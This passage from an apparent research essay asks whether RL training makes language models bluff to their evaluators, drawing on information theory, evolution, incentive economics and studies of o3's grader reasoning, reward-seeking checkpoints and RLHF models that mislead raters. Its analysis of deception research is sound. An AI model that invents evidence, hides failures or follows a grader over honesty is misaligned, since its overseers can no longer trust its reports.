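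Experiments with very small updates fit this view. Thinking Machines, an AI company, compared full training, which updates all of a model's parameters, with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes them and trains a small add-on. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the smallest add-on, with 3 million parameters, reached the same accuracy as full training of the 8-billion-parameter model. In a larger experiment, models trained either way learned to check their own work and backtrack from mistakes.

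*TinyLoRA*, a paper from Meta's FAIR laboratory, gives a more extreme example. According to a summary by DAIR.AI, reinforcement learning brought a model with 7 billion parameters to 91% on a test of grade-school mathematics while changing only 13 parameters. Even at 32 bits each, 13 parameters hold only 416 bits, about as much as a short sentence. That is too little to contain a method for solving word problems, so the training must mainly have drawn on abilities the model already had.

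That model belonged to the Qwen2.5 family, whose developers had pretrained it on data that improves performance at mathematics. Thinking Machines avoided Qwen models in some of its work because this pretraining makes it harder to tell what a model learns only during reinforcement learning. The small size of an update is also imperfect evidence because, as the 2026 essay on inefficiency notes, a small change in a large model's parameters can change its behaviour a great deal. A more direct test would be to sample the pretrained model many thousands of times and count how often the behaviour already appears.

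Reinforcement learning has produced new behaviour elsewhere. Patel's example is Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016 and which no expert expected. AlphaGo trained by playing against itself. Because its opponent was equally strong, its chance of winning stayed near one half, so it could always learn from the result, and each small improvement built on the one before. A language model could learn an unfamiliar deception the same way if each step earned slightly more approval than the last. GPT-5.1 Thinking's habit of using a calculator tool to avoid citations may be an example, since people have written very little about such a trick, though its parts may all have been familiar.

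The second premise holds whether reinforcement learning only amplifies existing behaviour or can also create new behaviour. Bluffing, false confidence and invented excuses are common in human text, so amplification alone could make them the norm. If reinforcement learning can also create behaviour, training might produce a wider range of deceptions, but the more unusual ones would take longer to learn and would need rewards at the intermediate stages.

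### How much one verdict can teach

Once a behaviour appears, the speed at which a model learns it depends partly on how much information each judgement carries. Information theory measures this by surprise. Learning that an event of probability *p* has happened gives −log₂ *p* bits. If a model has probability *p* of producing the right answer, then showing it that answer gives −log₂ *p* bits. This is what happens in pretraining, where the answer is the next token (a word or a piece of one). A pass/fail verdict on an attempt gives, on average, at most

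H(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits. At a pass rate of 1%, a pass would be worth 6.6 bits but happens once in a hundred attempts, while each of the 99 failures is worth about 0.014 bits. The average comes to 0.08 bits.

| Chance of a correct answer | Bits from seeing the answer | Bits from a pass/fail verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 16.6 | 0.0002 |
| 1% | 6.6 | 0.08 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.47 |
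| 50% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 0.47 |

The verdict carries more information once the model is usually right, but by then the model has less left to learn. Patel points out that most of training happens in the upper rows, because each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes roughly as much computing power as the one before.

A verdict reveals even less about deception than these small figures suggest. In the worked example, the evaluator approved the bluffing policy 66% of the time and the honest policy 58%. If the model follows each policy in half of its attempts, the evaluator approves 62% overall, and an average verdict carries 0.96 bits. Only about 0.005 bits of that depends on which policy the model followed. The rest reflects whether the model solved the task and whether the evaluator happened to be lenient. If the model bluffs in 1% of attempts, the part that depends on the policy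 drops to about 0.0002 bits, so it would take about 5,000 verdicts to gain one bit about whether bluffing wins more approval.

The gap between reinforcement learning and imitation widens as attempts get longer. In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord estimates that pretraining provides about 3 bits of information per token for most of its course. As a rough check, he compares GPT-4's estimated size with its estimated training data and finds that the model has room for about 3 bits per token. A reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it is graded once, so it receives less than 0.0001 bits per token. An agent that works on a task for hours may write a million tokens.

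These are upper limits on what a model could learn, and Ord warns that actual learning may fall well below them. He also notes that developers can sometimes give partial credit, which conveys more information than a pass or fail, and that some bits are far more useful than others. For example, the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board may take many bits to record but have no use.

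*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* builds on that last point. In practice, reinforcement learning often makes large gains within a few hundred or a few thousand updates, and sometimes within ten, which would be nearly impossible in pretraining. The essay's explanation is that most of the information in a text is irrelevant to the task, while the reward carries information only about success. It cites the finding that a model improves less by imitating its own successful attempts token by token than by reinforcement learning on the same kind of task. The explanation, which the author calls speculative, assumes that the reward measures exactly what the developer wants.

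The same reasoning gives cause for concern if the reward favours bluffs, because pretraining's many other lessons no longer dilute the push toward bluffing. The verdicts carry few bits of information, but that can be enough to choose between two behaviours the model already has.

### Bits per generation

Natural selection also relies on a crude signal, the number of offspring an animal leaves. Using a simple model, the physicist David MacKay found that a population that varies only by mutation gains up to roughly 1 bit of information per generation from this signal. With sexual recombination, the gain can be of the order of √*G* bits, where *G* is the size of the genome in bits. Worden quotes this model and then disputes it.

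A simple model shows where the square root comes from. Suppose a genome has 10,000 bits, each good or bad at random, and fitness is the number of good bits. The average animal has 5,000 good bits, with a standard deviation of 50. If only the fitter half breeds, the breeders average about 40 more good bits than the population average. Without recombination, their offspring are near-copies of them, the variety soon runs out, and further progress depends on mutations. With recombination, the offspring receive new mixtures of their parents' genes, the spread largely recovers, and the next generation can gain nearly as much again. For a genome like ours, which Worden puts at about 100 million bits, the gain would be on the order of 10,000 bits per generation.

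Worden thinks this figure has no bearing on real species, because it holds only if every gene adds its own small contribution to fitness. In a chain of chemical reactions, one missing enzyme can stop the whole chain, so the contributions multiply instead. Many deceptions can also fail because one part is wrong. A firefly that copied another species' flash but got the interval wrong would attract nobody. Worden's own limit for a species with *N* offspring per pair is log₂(*N*/2) bits per generation, whether or not it reproduces sexually. With sixteen offspring, the limit is 3 bits, shared among all of the animal's evolving traits.

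Yudkowsky's essay uses the same example of 16 offspring and arrives at the same 3 bits. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* adds a square-root correction like MacKay's. Under random mating, removing the worse half of a population lowers the average number of harmful mutations per individual, *N*, by about √*N*.

In *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) proved a more general limit. They measure information by how far selection has shifted the likely outcomes of evolution from what mutation and chance would have produced. In one generation, a population can gain at most its size multiplied by a measure of how much fitness varies within it, or twice that if selection acts on both parents. Earlier limits, including Worden's, were stricter because they came from models that left out chance. For the same amount of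 selection, weak selection on many genes yields much more information than driving one gene through the population in a single generation.

If we again treat the worked example's scores as relative numbers of offspring and assume that half the population bluffs, the limit of Hledík and colleagues is about 0.003 bits per animal, or 3 bits per generation for 1,000 animals that reproduce asexually. In training, the pass/fail verdict on a rollout carried about 0.005 bits of information on the same difference. The two measures are not identical, but they suggest that one animal's reproductive success and one rollout's reward are about equally poor guides to whether bluffing is advantageous.

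Training is faster mainly because feedback comes sooner. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 updates, with 512 attempts per update. By the estimate above, one update would provide about 2.6 bits about bluffing in an evenly mixed model, close to what one generation provides for the 1,000 animals. In humans, 10,400 generations take about 260,000 years. Some bacteria divide every 20 minutes in good conditions and could complete that many generations in under five months, so training's speed advantage over evolution in general is smaller than its advantage over human evolution.

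By Ord's estimates, GPT-4 was pretrained on about 10 trillion tokens at 3 bits each. The total of 30 trillion bits is more than 5 million times the most that the verdicts used to train DeepSeek-R1-Zero could have carried.

### The genome-bottleneck argument about honesty

In *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that the difference in information is a reason training might not produce honesty even where evolution did. Our ancestors did better if others thought them honest and friendly. One way to seem honest is to care about honesty, and another is to lie only when it is safe and profitable. Knowing when lying is safe takes a great deal of information.

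Natural selection could not supply detailed information about when a lie would succeed, because everything it passed on had to fit in a genome of about 750 megabytes, much of it repetitive, and it could add only a few bits per generation. Our ancestors also had to look honest before they were clever enough to judge for themselves when lying would work. Genes for real honesty were a simple solution, so evolution sometimes produced people who care about the truth. Gradient-based training adjusts billions of parameters directly and can store vast numbers of conversational patterns, so it needs a simple solution much less. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that it still has some bias toward simple solutions.

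I think this argument conflates two ways in which a model learns, though this is my own reasoning and not a published result. Yudkowsky and Soares are right about how much gradient-based training can absorb from batches of text, which is what they have in mind. But deception is rewarded through the evaluator's feedback, which in reinforcement learning is often a single number per attempt. The verdicts on DeepSeek-R1-Zero's attempts carried at most 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte, which is roughly a thousandth of the genome's capacity. A complete guide to lying could not fit through that channel, just as it could not fit in our genes.

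Reinforcement learning also works through a narrow channel, but it need not favour honesty, because pretraining has already supplied deceptive behaviour. Evolution had to encode a rule such as "lie when nobody can check" in genes, whereas reinforcement learning only has to select it from the model's existing behaviour. The rarer the behaviour, the more bits this takes. Suppose that a pretrained model, after failing at a task, admits the failure 95% of the time, bluffs indiscriminately 4% of the time, and bluffs only when the user cannot check in the remaining 1%. Selecting indiscriminate bluffing takes log₂ 25, or 4.6 bits, and selecting the policy of bluffing only when the user cannot check takes log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits, which is only 2 bits more.

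So the conclusion partly holds, but for a different reason, which is the order in which the abilities develop. On Yudkowsky and Soares's account, humans needed to look honest before they could judge when lying was safe. A language model learns a great deal about when people get away with lies before any evaluator rewards it for seeming honest, so by the time those rewards begin, honesty is no longer the only easy way to earn them.

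The same calculation is partly reassuring. In the example, honesty is by far the most common response at the start, so keeping it takes almost no information, and training does not push the model away from it if the evaluator scores admissions at least as well as bluffs. In his account of uneven abilities, Patel argues that a simple heuristic appears often during training and spreads until it crowds out a more complex general policy that the model rarely samples. Indiscriminate bluffing might likewise take over before the model learns to bluff selectively, but if the evaluator catches enough indiscriminate bluffs, selective bluffing will score higher and may overtake it.

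The human side of the argument is also weaker than it looks. Fireflies have small genomes too, and some of them deceive to get food. People with ordinary genes learn during their lives when a lie is safe, because a genome can build a brain that learns what the genome does not contain. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say that evolution builds honest agents only sometimes and that most species are unlike us in this respect. A small genome may have made human honesty more likely, but it clearly isn't enough to produce honesty.

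An experiment could separate the effect of the channel's size from that of the order of learning. Researchers could train several copies of a pretrained model on the same flawed feedback, which approves bluffs only when the evaluator cannot check them. Reinforcement learning would change every parameter in some copies and only a handful in others, as in *TinyLoRA*. If a narrow channel favours honesty, the copies with few trainable parameters should stay more honest, or at least bluff less selectively, than the others once both have learned the task equally well. If they learn to bluff selectively just as readily, a narrow channel does little to prevent deception in a model that already knows how to lie. Repeating the experiment with models whose pretraining text contained fewer lies would show how much the behaviours learned in pretraining contribute.

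## Institutional incentives and people who want the reward

An institution can end up with false figures because its staff fake whatever earns a bonus, or because methods that produce flattering figures spread through promotion and copying, even though nobody means to mislead. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) illustrates the unplanned process with giraffes. Their necks grew longer over the generations because long-necked animals got more food and left more offspring, although no giraffe stretched its neck.

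Donald Campbell wrote in 1976 that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts what it was meant to monitor. Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart's 1975 paper on monetary policy, is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Both laws predict that measures will become unreliable, but neither specifies whether anyone plans it. Whether someone plans it matters for the comparison with AI, because a person who wants a reward can respond to a threat before anyone carries it out, whereas a process of selection cannot.

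### Gaming a measure on purpose

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents the standard economic model of gaming. A worker divides effort among several activities, and the employer pays according to a performance measure that reflects some of them more than others. The worker puts effort into each activity until the pay for a little more would only just make up for the extra effort. One example is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity and creative thinking to drill the basic skills on the test. The model also covers activities that raise the measure without benefiting the employer, such as manipulating the accounts.

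A version with two activities is enough to show how this works. Let *t* be true effort and *s* the effort that goes into gaming. The measure is *t* + *gs*, where *g* is the amount that one unit of gaming adds to it, and the employer pays *a* per unit of the measure. Effort becomes harder the more of it the worker supplies, so the costs are *t*²/2 for true effort and *ks*²/2 for gaming, with a low *k* when gaming is easy. The worker maximises

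*a*(*t* + *gs*) − *t*²/2 − *ks*²/2

An extra unit of true effort earns *a* and costs *t*, so the worker chooses *t* = *a*. An extra unit of gaming earns *ag* and costs *ks*, so the worker chooses *s* = *ag*/*k*. With *a* = *g* = 1 and *k* = 0.5, true effort is 1, gaming is 2, and the measure is 3, two-thirds of which comes from gaming.

Now suppose the worker expects to pay *f* for each unit of gaming, where *f* is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. Gaming drops to (*ag* − *f*)/*k*, or to zero if *f* is at least as large as *ag*. In the example, an expected fine of 0.5 halves the gaming and an expected fine of 1 removes it, while true effort stays at 1. If inspectors catch only one unit in ten, the actual fine has to be 10 to remove the gaming.

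An employer who cannot detect gaming has to weaken the incentive instead. Suppose each unit of true effort is worth 1 to the employer. At full pay, the worker produces 1 unit of value but spends 0.5 on real work and 1 on gaming, so employer and worker are jointly 0.5 worse off than if no work had been done. The pay rate that maximizes their joint gain is *k*/(*k* + *g*²), or one-third, which yields a gain of about 0.17. Gaming is still twice as large as true effort, because their ratio is *g*/*k* at any rate of pay.

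Sometimes it is best to pay a fixed wage with no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a builder whose punctuality is easy to measure but whose courtesy and attention to detail are not. If all of these draw on the same limited attention and the unmeasured qualities are essential, a bonus for finishing on time makes the builder neglect those qualities. The argument relies on people being willing to do some work without a bonus.

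*Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) uses a similar model and gives several real cases. Managers at the food company H.J. Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year, so they shifted the timing of shipments and prepaid for services to make growth look steady. Sears paid its car mechanics according to the profit on repairs customers authorised, and the mechanics misled customers into authorising repairs they did not need.

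Gibbons also relays the economist George Baker's point that a measure is valuable if paying for it induces valuable actions, and that a high correlation with what the employer wants does not guarantee this. For example, a company's earnings and share price may rise and fall together because the business cycle affects both, yet paying managers for this year's earnings still encourages them to neglect the long run. Similarly, an automatic grader whose verdicts match those of experts on a model's ordinary answers may be a poor guide once training rewards the model according to those verdicts.

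### Cheating in Chicago classrooms

Economists can seldom count how many people game a measure, because those who do it well leave little evidence. *Rotten Apples* (Jacob and Levitt, 2003) estimates the number for teachers in Chicago's public schools. American schools had begun to attach serious consequences to test results. According to *Do Incentives Cause Teachers to Cheat?*, a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, Californian teachers could earn up to $25,000 extra if their schools made large gains, and some states made the entire staff of failing schools reapply for their jobs.

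Jacob and Levitt used scores from the Iowa Test for pupils in the third to seventh grades. Their algorithm looked for both unexpected swings in a class's scores and suspicious patterns in its pupils' answers. Either can have an innocent cause, since good teaching can make scores jump and pupils who learned the same material often give the same answers. But a teacher who alters answer sheets after the test tends to produce both signs together, such as a run of identical answers on many sheets in a class whose scores have just risen sharply.

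Jacob and Levitt estimated that serious cheating by teachers or administrators occurred in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year. The amount of cheating also appeared to respond strongly to fairly minor changes in incentives. In a follow-up, *Catching Cheating Teachers* (2002), they used their algorithm for detecting cheating to choose more than 100 classrooms for a closely monitored retest. Scores fell sharply in the classrooms the algorithm had marked as likely cheaters.

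The multitask model can explain why small changes had large effects. A teacher does not cheat at all while the expected gain from the first altered answer, *ag*, is below the expected penalty, *f*. If many teachers are just below that point, a slight rise in the stakes leads them to cheat. Jacob and Levitt also blame "bright line rules", which attach a large consequence to a fixed threshold. Under such a rule, altering two answers may make no difference to one teacher but decide whether another has a job. The pass/fail rewards common in reinforcement learning set a bright line on every task.

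The estimate is a minimum, since the method detects only serious cases. Even if the true figure were several times higher, most teachers under the same pressure would not have cheated in this way. Fear of discovery or conscience must have deterred most of them, which the model represents as a high cost of gaming. So the Chicago data support the claim that people exploit a weak evaluator more when the stakes rise, but not the claim that a weak evaluator makes deception the norm.

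### Laboratories in which nobody cheats

Smaldino and McElreath wanted to know whether science could deteriorate even if every researcher were honest. They simulated 100 laboratories testing hypotheses, only one in ten of which is true. Each laboratory has a power, which is its probability of detecting a true effect, and a level of effort from 1 to 100, which represents how rigorous its methods are. More effort reduces false positives but slows the work. Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones.

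At each time step, one laboratory closes and another founds a successor. The founder is the laboratory with the highest accumulated payoff, which comes mainly from publications, among ten drawn at random. The successor inherits its founder's methods with occasional small random changes, and no laboratory adjusts its methods to publish more.

In the first version, effort stays fixed and power can evolve. Power rises until every laboratory confirms every hypothesis it tests, true or false. Smaldino and McElreath call this unrealistic, because institutions can check some aspects of power. They therefore held power at 0.8 and let effort evolve, and effort fell to near its minimum. Their formulas show what a laboratory gains by cutting corners:

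| Effort | Chance of starting a study per step | False positive rate | Papers per 100 steps | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 (starting value) | 0.63 | 5% | 8 | 36% |
| 15 | 0.76 | 20% | 20 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 67% | 68 | 88% |

A laboratory at the lowest level of effort publishes nearly nine times as much as one at the starting level. Faster work accounts for a factor of 1.6, and a greater share of positive results for a factor of 5.4. Only the gain from positive results fits the definition of functional deception, because sloppy methods produce it by causing journals to mistake false results for discoveries. Faster work would help a careless laboratory even if nobody believed its papers.

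Smaldino and McElreath then added a severe form of inspection to the simulation. Laboratories could repeat one another's published studies, and every replication could be published for half the value of a new finding. A laboratory whose result failed to replicate lost 100 times what the paper had earned it. The replication rate evolved from 1% of studies to about 8%, but effort still collapsed. When they fixed the rate at 25% or even 50%, effort declined more slowly but still fell to its minimum.

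With enough replication, careful laboratories can do better on average, but the highest payoffs still go to careless ones that nobody has caught. This matters because the highest earner in a draw of ten founds each new laboratory. Suppose a careful laboratory always earns 10, while a careless one has a 60% chance of escaping detection and earning 15, and otherwise loses 85. The careless laboratories average −25. Yet in a draw of five of each kind, there is a 99% chance that at least one careless laboratory escapes detection, in which case a careless laboratory founds the new one.

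Evidence from actual science is less clear than the simulation. Smaldino and McElreath collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences, covering papers from 1960 to 2011. On average, studies had only a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and power showed no sign of improving despite decades of complaints. We would expect low power to persist if incentives favoured weak studies, but the simulation predicts that power will decline, and in these reviews it stayed level. Power may already have been as low as it could go by 1960, or something else, such as the expense of large studies, may have kept it low. Smaldino and McElreath think the explanation probably involves both researchers who respond to incentives and researchers who do their best with methods that selection has favoured.

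### Rewards that people want and rewards that alter a model

The multitask model works only if the employee wants the pay. A policy gradient makes high-scoring rollouts more probable whether or not the network has any attitude to its score. In this respect, training is much closer to the simulated laboratories, where careless methods spread without anyone preferring them.

The difference is clearest with penalties. If a company announces that it will fine anyone who inflates a report, an employee who believes the announcement can stop right away, and the company may never have to fine anyone. A penalty in training has a direct effect only after the model has bluffed in a rollout and the evaluator has caught it. In the earlier worked example, the evaluator rejects 70% of bluffs, so if the model bluffs on 1% of failed tasks, the penalty applies to only about seven failures in a thousand. Situations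 that never come up in training produce no penalties.

Penalties push behavior in the same direction under deterrence and training. If the evaluator in that example scored each rejected bluff at −*c* instead of 0, a bluff would earn 0.3 − 0.7*c* on average and an honest admission would still earn 0.1, so honesty would earn more once *c* exceeded about 0.29. A rational employee with the same payoffs would switch to honesty at the same threshold, but immediately, whereas the model would change through many small updates.

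Smaldino and McElreath's discouraging result about penalties applies less to training than it seems to. Penalties fail in their simulated laboratories because only the winner of each draw reproduces. A policy gradient averages over all the rollouts, including those that incurred the penalty, so a few lucky bluffs cannot outweigh many penalized ones. Some training methods do resemble the simulation, because they keep the best of several attempts, discard the rest and train the model to imitate what they kept. Under such a method, a heavy penalty has no more effect than a light one, because the method discards a caught bluff either way.

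Developers also have no equivalent to an employer's option of paying less. Because GRPO divides score differences by their standard deviation, halving every reward leaves the training update unchanged. Giving every attempt the same reward, the equivalent of a fixed wage, would teach the model nothing. Developers can change the evaluator, and experiments with fallible human raters give more direct evidence about the effects of doing so than evidence from workplaces does.

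Wanting the reward also makes people more inventive. A manager who hopes for a bonus can think up an accounting trick that nobody at the company has tried. A model that doesn't want its reward can be reinforced only for tricks that appear in its rollouts. But a few inventors may be enough. Smaldino and McElreath point out that a strategy devised by cheats may spread through its success to people who would never have devised it. Through pretraining, a model likewise learns many tricks that people have invented.

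### Whether a model can come to want its reward

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2022 that people often mistake reinforcement for a goal. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, he imagines a person who trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever computations led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. The robot may later learn that the button causes these changes. But nothing has reinforced thoughts about the button, so the robot has no particular reason to seize it.

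Turner gives two reasons to doubt that selecting for high reward in training will produce models that pursue reward. First, evolution selected for leaving descendants, yet humans mostly care about other things. Second, selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always accompanies it. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing in the room, training favours a robot that seeks red things as much as one that seeks reward.

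Turner's claim is about motives, so it doesn't affect the five premises. If he is right, a model that learns to bluff is more like a careless laboratory than a cheating teacher.

Turner restricts the argument to policy gradient methods that do not plan with a model of their environment. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted in reply, the writer Gwern objected that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Part of this dispute is about wording, since an algorithm can be designed to increase reward without the resulting model aiming at it. Pretraining is a more serious difficulty, and Turner said he had not yet analysed its effect. His robot starts without any concept of reward, whereas a language model has been trained on text about graders, test scores and reinforcement learning before it receives its first reward.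 Thoughts about the grader can therefore appear in its early rollouts and be strengthened like any others. Partly for this reason, Turner now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022.

Some recent models do reason about their graders. In March 2026, OpenAI researchers Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya described how such reasoning increased as the company trained its reasoning model o3 to be more capable. They call it "metagaming", meaning reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of the task. In one test, the model is given a software problem that cannot be fixed, to see whether it will claim to have fixed it. Metagaming appeared in 62% of attempts late in the capability training and in 58% of the released model's attempts. It was far rarer in ordinary use, appearing in about 0.03% of the assistant's turns in a sample of ChatGPT traffic.

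A model can think about its grader without wanting the grader's approval, just as a person may wonder what an examiner is looking for and then write something else. In many of Schoen and Nitishinskaya's tests, metagaming increased while misbehaviour stayed about equally frequent. To find out whether a model wants approval, researchers have to change what it believes about its grader and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

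In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested checkpoints from o3's training that had received no safety training. They trained two copies of each checkpoint on invented articles and textbooks. One copy read that a grader rewards a certain coding style and that an authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite style. The other copy read the reverse. If each copy follows the grader it read about, the difference in their coding style measures how far the model follows the grader's preference over the authority's. This difference tended to grow from early to late checkpoints, but it stayed near zero in comparisons between authorities other than the grader.

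Højmark and colleagues then repeated the experiment with honesty. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds that it cannot finish the task without it. One copy had read that the grader rewards finishing at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had read the reverse. This belief had little effect on the early checkpoint's honesty but affected the late checkpoint's much more. A test about falsifying regulatory reports gave the same result.

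The late checkpoint changed its behaviour in response to documents about rewards, much as an employee might after reading a bonus scheme, although nobody had rewarded it for acting on those documents. Simple reinforcement cannot produce this kind of response to an announcement, but the checkpoint apparently developed it through reinforcement learning. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* found a similar trend in a simpler setting, where capability training made a model favour hints about reward over direct instructions.

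Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values approval for its own sake or uses it to protect some other aim. A learned reflex to satisfy any grader might produce the same gap without anything we would call wanting. In the discussion of *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, one participant argues that the behaviour of Anthropic's Opus models looks more like obeying an overpowering urge than pursuing a goal such as pleasing a judge. Another replies that the experiments with contrasting beliefs show real adaptation to the grader. The experiments do show that beliefs about the grader affect behaviour, but an urge triggered by those beliefs would have the same effect.

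Telling a model in a prompt what the grader wants is a less reliable test, because the model may doubt the claim or notice the experiment. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper on this work, counted how often models recognised such a prompt as a test of their preferences and then went against the grader's stated preference. The o3 checkpoints rarely did this, while the later GPT-5.5 did it much more often, but only when the grader's preference appeared in the user's message.

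### What institutional cases can support

The laboratory simulation is the better guide to how deception first spreads in training. It shows that an evaluator's mistakes can make misleading methods dominant in a community where everyone acts in good faith, which supports the third premise, amplification. But the simulation relies on strong assumptions about publication, so it shows only that this process can happen, not how often it does. Its pessimistic conclusion about inspection also depends on letting only winners reproduce, a rule that fits a crowded academic job market, or perhaps competition between firms' models, better than the updating of a single model.

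The Chicago teachers understood what the test scores were for, so their sensitivity to small changes in the stakes is weak evidence about a model that merely repeats what training has reinforced. It is more relevant to a model like the late o3 checkpoint. A developer could discourage deception in such a model, even in situations that training never covered, by convincing it that the grader punishes bluffs. But the same model might bluff wherever it believed that nobody was grading, just as a teacher who fears only the retest might cheat in a year without one.

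A developer can investigate which of these applies to a particular model. The economics of incentives is relevant if the model becomes more honest after reading that its grader penalizes bluffing, before it has received any penalty. If it changes only after penalties have altered its parameters, the simulated laboratories are the closer comparison.

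## Evaluators that designers write and can rewrite

An AI developer can replace a training evaluator quickly, as a breeder can decide to select for a different coat. A bird that overlooks stick insects cannot redesign its eyesight, and its descendants may take many generations to see better. If a new evaluator no longer scores a false impression above an honest alternative, the first premise of the inference fails from then on. If it scores honesty higher, further training also removes deception that has already spread, and the fourth premise fails too. Whether the inference holds therefore depends largely on which errors an evaluator makes and how long developers take to notice them.

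### Random and exploitable errors

Suppose a grader means to approve every honest admission of failure and reject every bluff, but presses the wrong button at random 30% of the time in both cases. The grader then approves 70% of admissions and 30% of bluffs, so honesty still scores 0.4 higher. If a share *e* of verdicts is wrong at random, the gap is 1 − 2*e*, which stays positive until half the verdicts are wrong. Random errors slow learning and may make bluffing score higher in a particular batch, but over many batches they favour neither behaviour. If a grader means to reject all failed work, admitted or not, honesty has no advantage, and random errors raise the approval of bluffs and admissions equally.

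A grader's error rewards deception when it depends on something the model controls. If a grader tends to believe wrong answers that come with statistics, the model can get them accepted by inventing statistics.

Such a weakness can look small before training. In the running example, the evaluator approves 30% of bluffs. Suppose a fifth of those bluffs contain invented figures, and the evaluator approves 90% of these but only 15% of the others. An auditor who tested the evaluator on the model's early output would still measure an average of 30%. But training reinforces the bluffs with invented figures most strongly. As they displace the others, the approval rate for bluffs rises from 30% towards 90%, even though the evaluator hasn't changed, and the advantage of bluffing grows from 0.08 towards 0.32 per task.

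### How far a repair has to go

A designer can remove the original advantage of bluffing by making the evaluator stricter about bluffs or more lenient toward admissions of failure. The model in the example solves 60 tasks in 100, and the evaluator approves 54 of those regardless of how the model handles the 40 it fails.

| Evaluator | Bluffs approved | Admissions approved | Approvals if honest | Approvals if bluffing |
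|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30% | 10% | 58 | 66 |
| Stricter about bluffs | 10% | 10% | 58 | 58 |
| Kinder to admissions | 30% | 30% | 66 | 66 |
| Both changes | 10% | 30% | 66 | 58 |

Either change alone gives bluffing and honesty the same score, so training stops encouraging bluffing but doesn't discourage it. A model that already bluffs on 90% of its failures would keep doing so, because a policy gradient needs a difference in score to change its behaviour. Only both changes together would train it back to honesty.

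Approving bluffs and admissions at the same rate is also not enough to make a model admit doubt when it is unsure whether it has failed. Let *q* be the chance that its answer is right. If the evaluator approves 90% of right answers, 10% of bluffs and 10% of admissions, presenting the answer as finished earns 0.1 + 0.8*q* on average, which is more than the 0.1 for admitting doubt whenever *q* is above zero. With both changes in place, admitting doubt earns 0.3, so presenting the answer earns more only if *q* is above 25%.

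Accepting more admissions is probably easier than catching more bluffs, because raters can readily recognise an admission and a new instruction may be enough. But it weakens the incentive to do the work, since an honest model now gets only 0.6 more for solving a task than for admitting failure, down from 0.8. Catching more bluffs takes time or expertise, and the approval rate has to fall for the most convincing bluffs as well as for the average one. An evaluator that learned to reject every invented figure would still approve 15% of the plainer bluffs, more than the 10% of admissions it approves.

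### Raters with three minutes to decide

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) reports the best-known experiment on whether ordinary training leads language models to exploit human raters. The experiment tested whether people became worse at judging a model's answers after the model was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method of training a language model against a reward model.

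In one task, the model read a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, hired through the freelancing site Upwork, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and earned twice as much for a correct decision. In the other, the model wrote a program to solve a competition-style problem, and 10 students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests.

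For reading, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models. One was trained on human judgements of similar arguments, and the other on votes from ChatbotArena, a public site where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest of a problem's unit tests, which are small checks of a program's output. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study had also relied on a few simple tests.

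Correctness barely improved in any of the three experiments, but approval rose in all of them. The last two columns cover questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers approved before | Wrong answers approved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, ChatbotArena votes | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
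| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it, so they had not become lazier. But its faulty programs were harder to read, and several passed every test an evaluator thought of. In the reading task, both versions of the model invented evidence, but the trained version's was more convincing.

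Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true answers and on the full sets of unit tests. Correctness improved, and people's tendency to accept wrong answers rose far less. This comparison is the most useful part of the study for the first premise because it changes the evaluator but keeps the training method the same.

These results are now in doubt. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs may explain much of the effect. They argue that the bugs made the training setup unrealistic and very easy to exploit. They corrected one of the experiments, reran it and found no evidence for the original claim. In the full post, they say they do not dispute the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people.

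We should therefore not use the figures in the table to estimate how much ordinary RLHF misleads people. If the bugs made the reward easy to exploit, the experiments may still show that training exploits the errors of a very bad evaluator. But they would provide little evidence of how often standard evaluators have errors that large.

### Feedback from users who cannot see what happened

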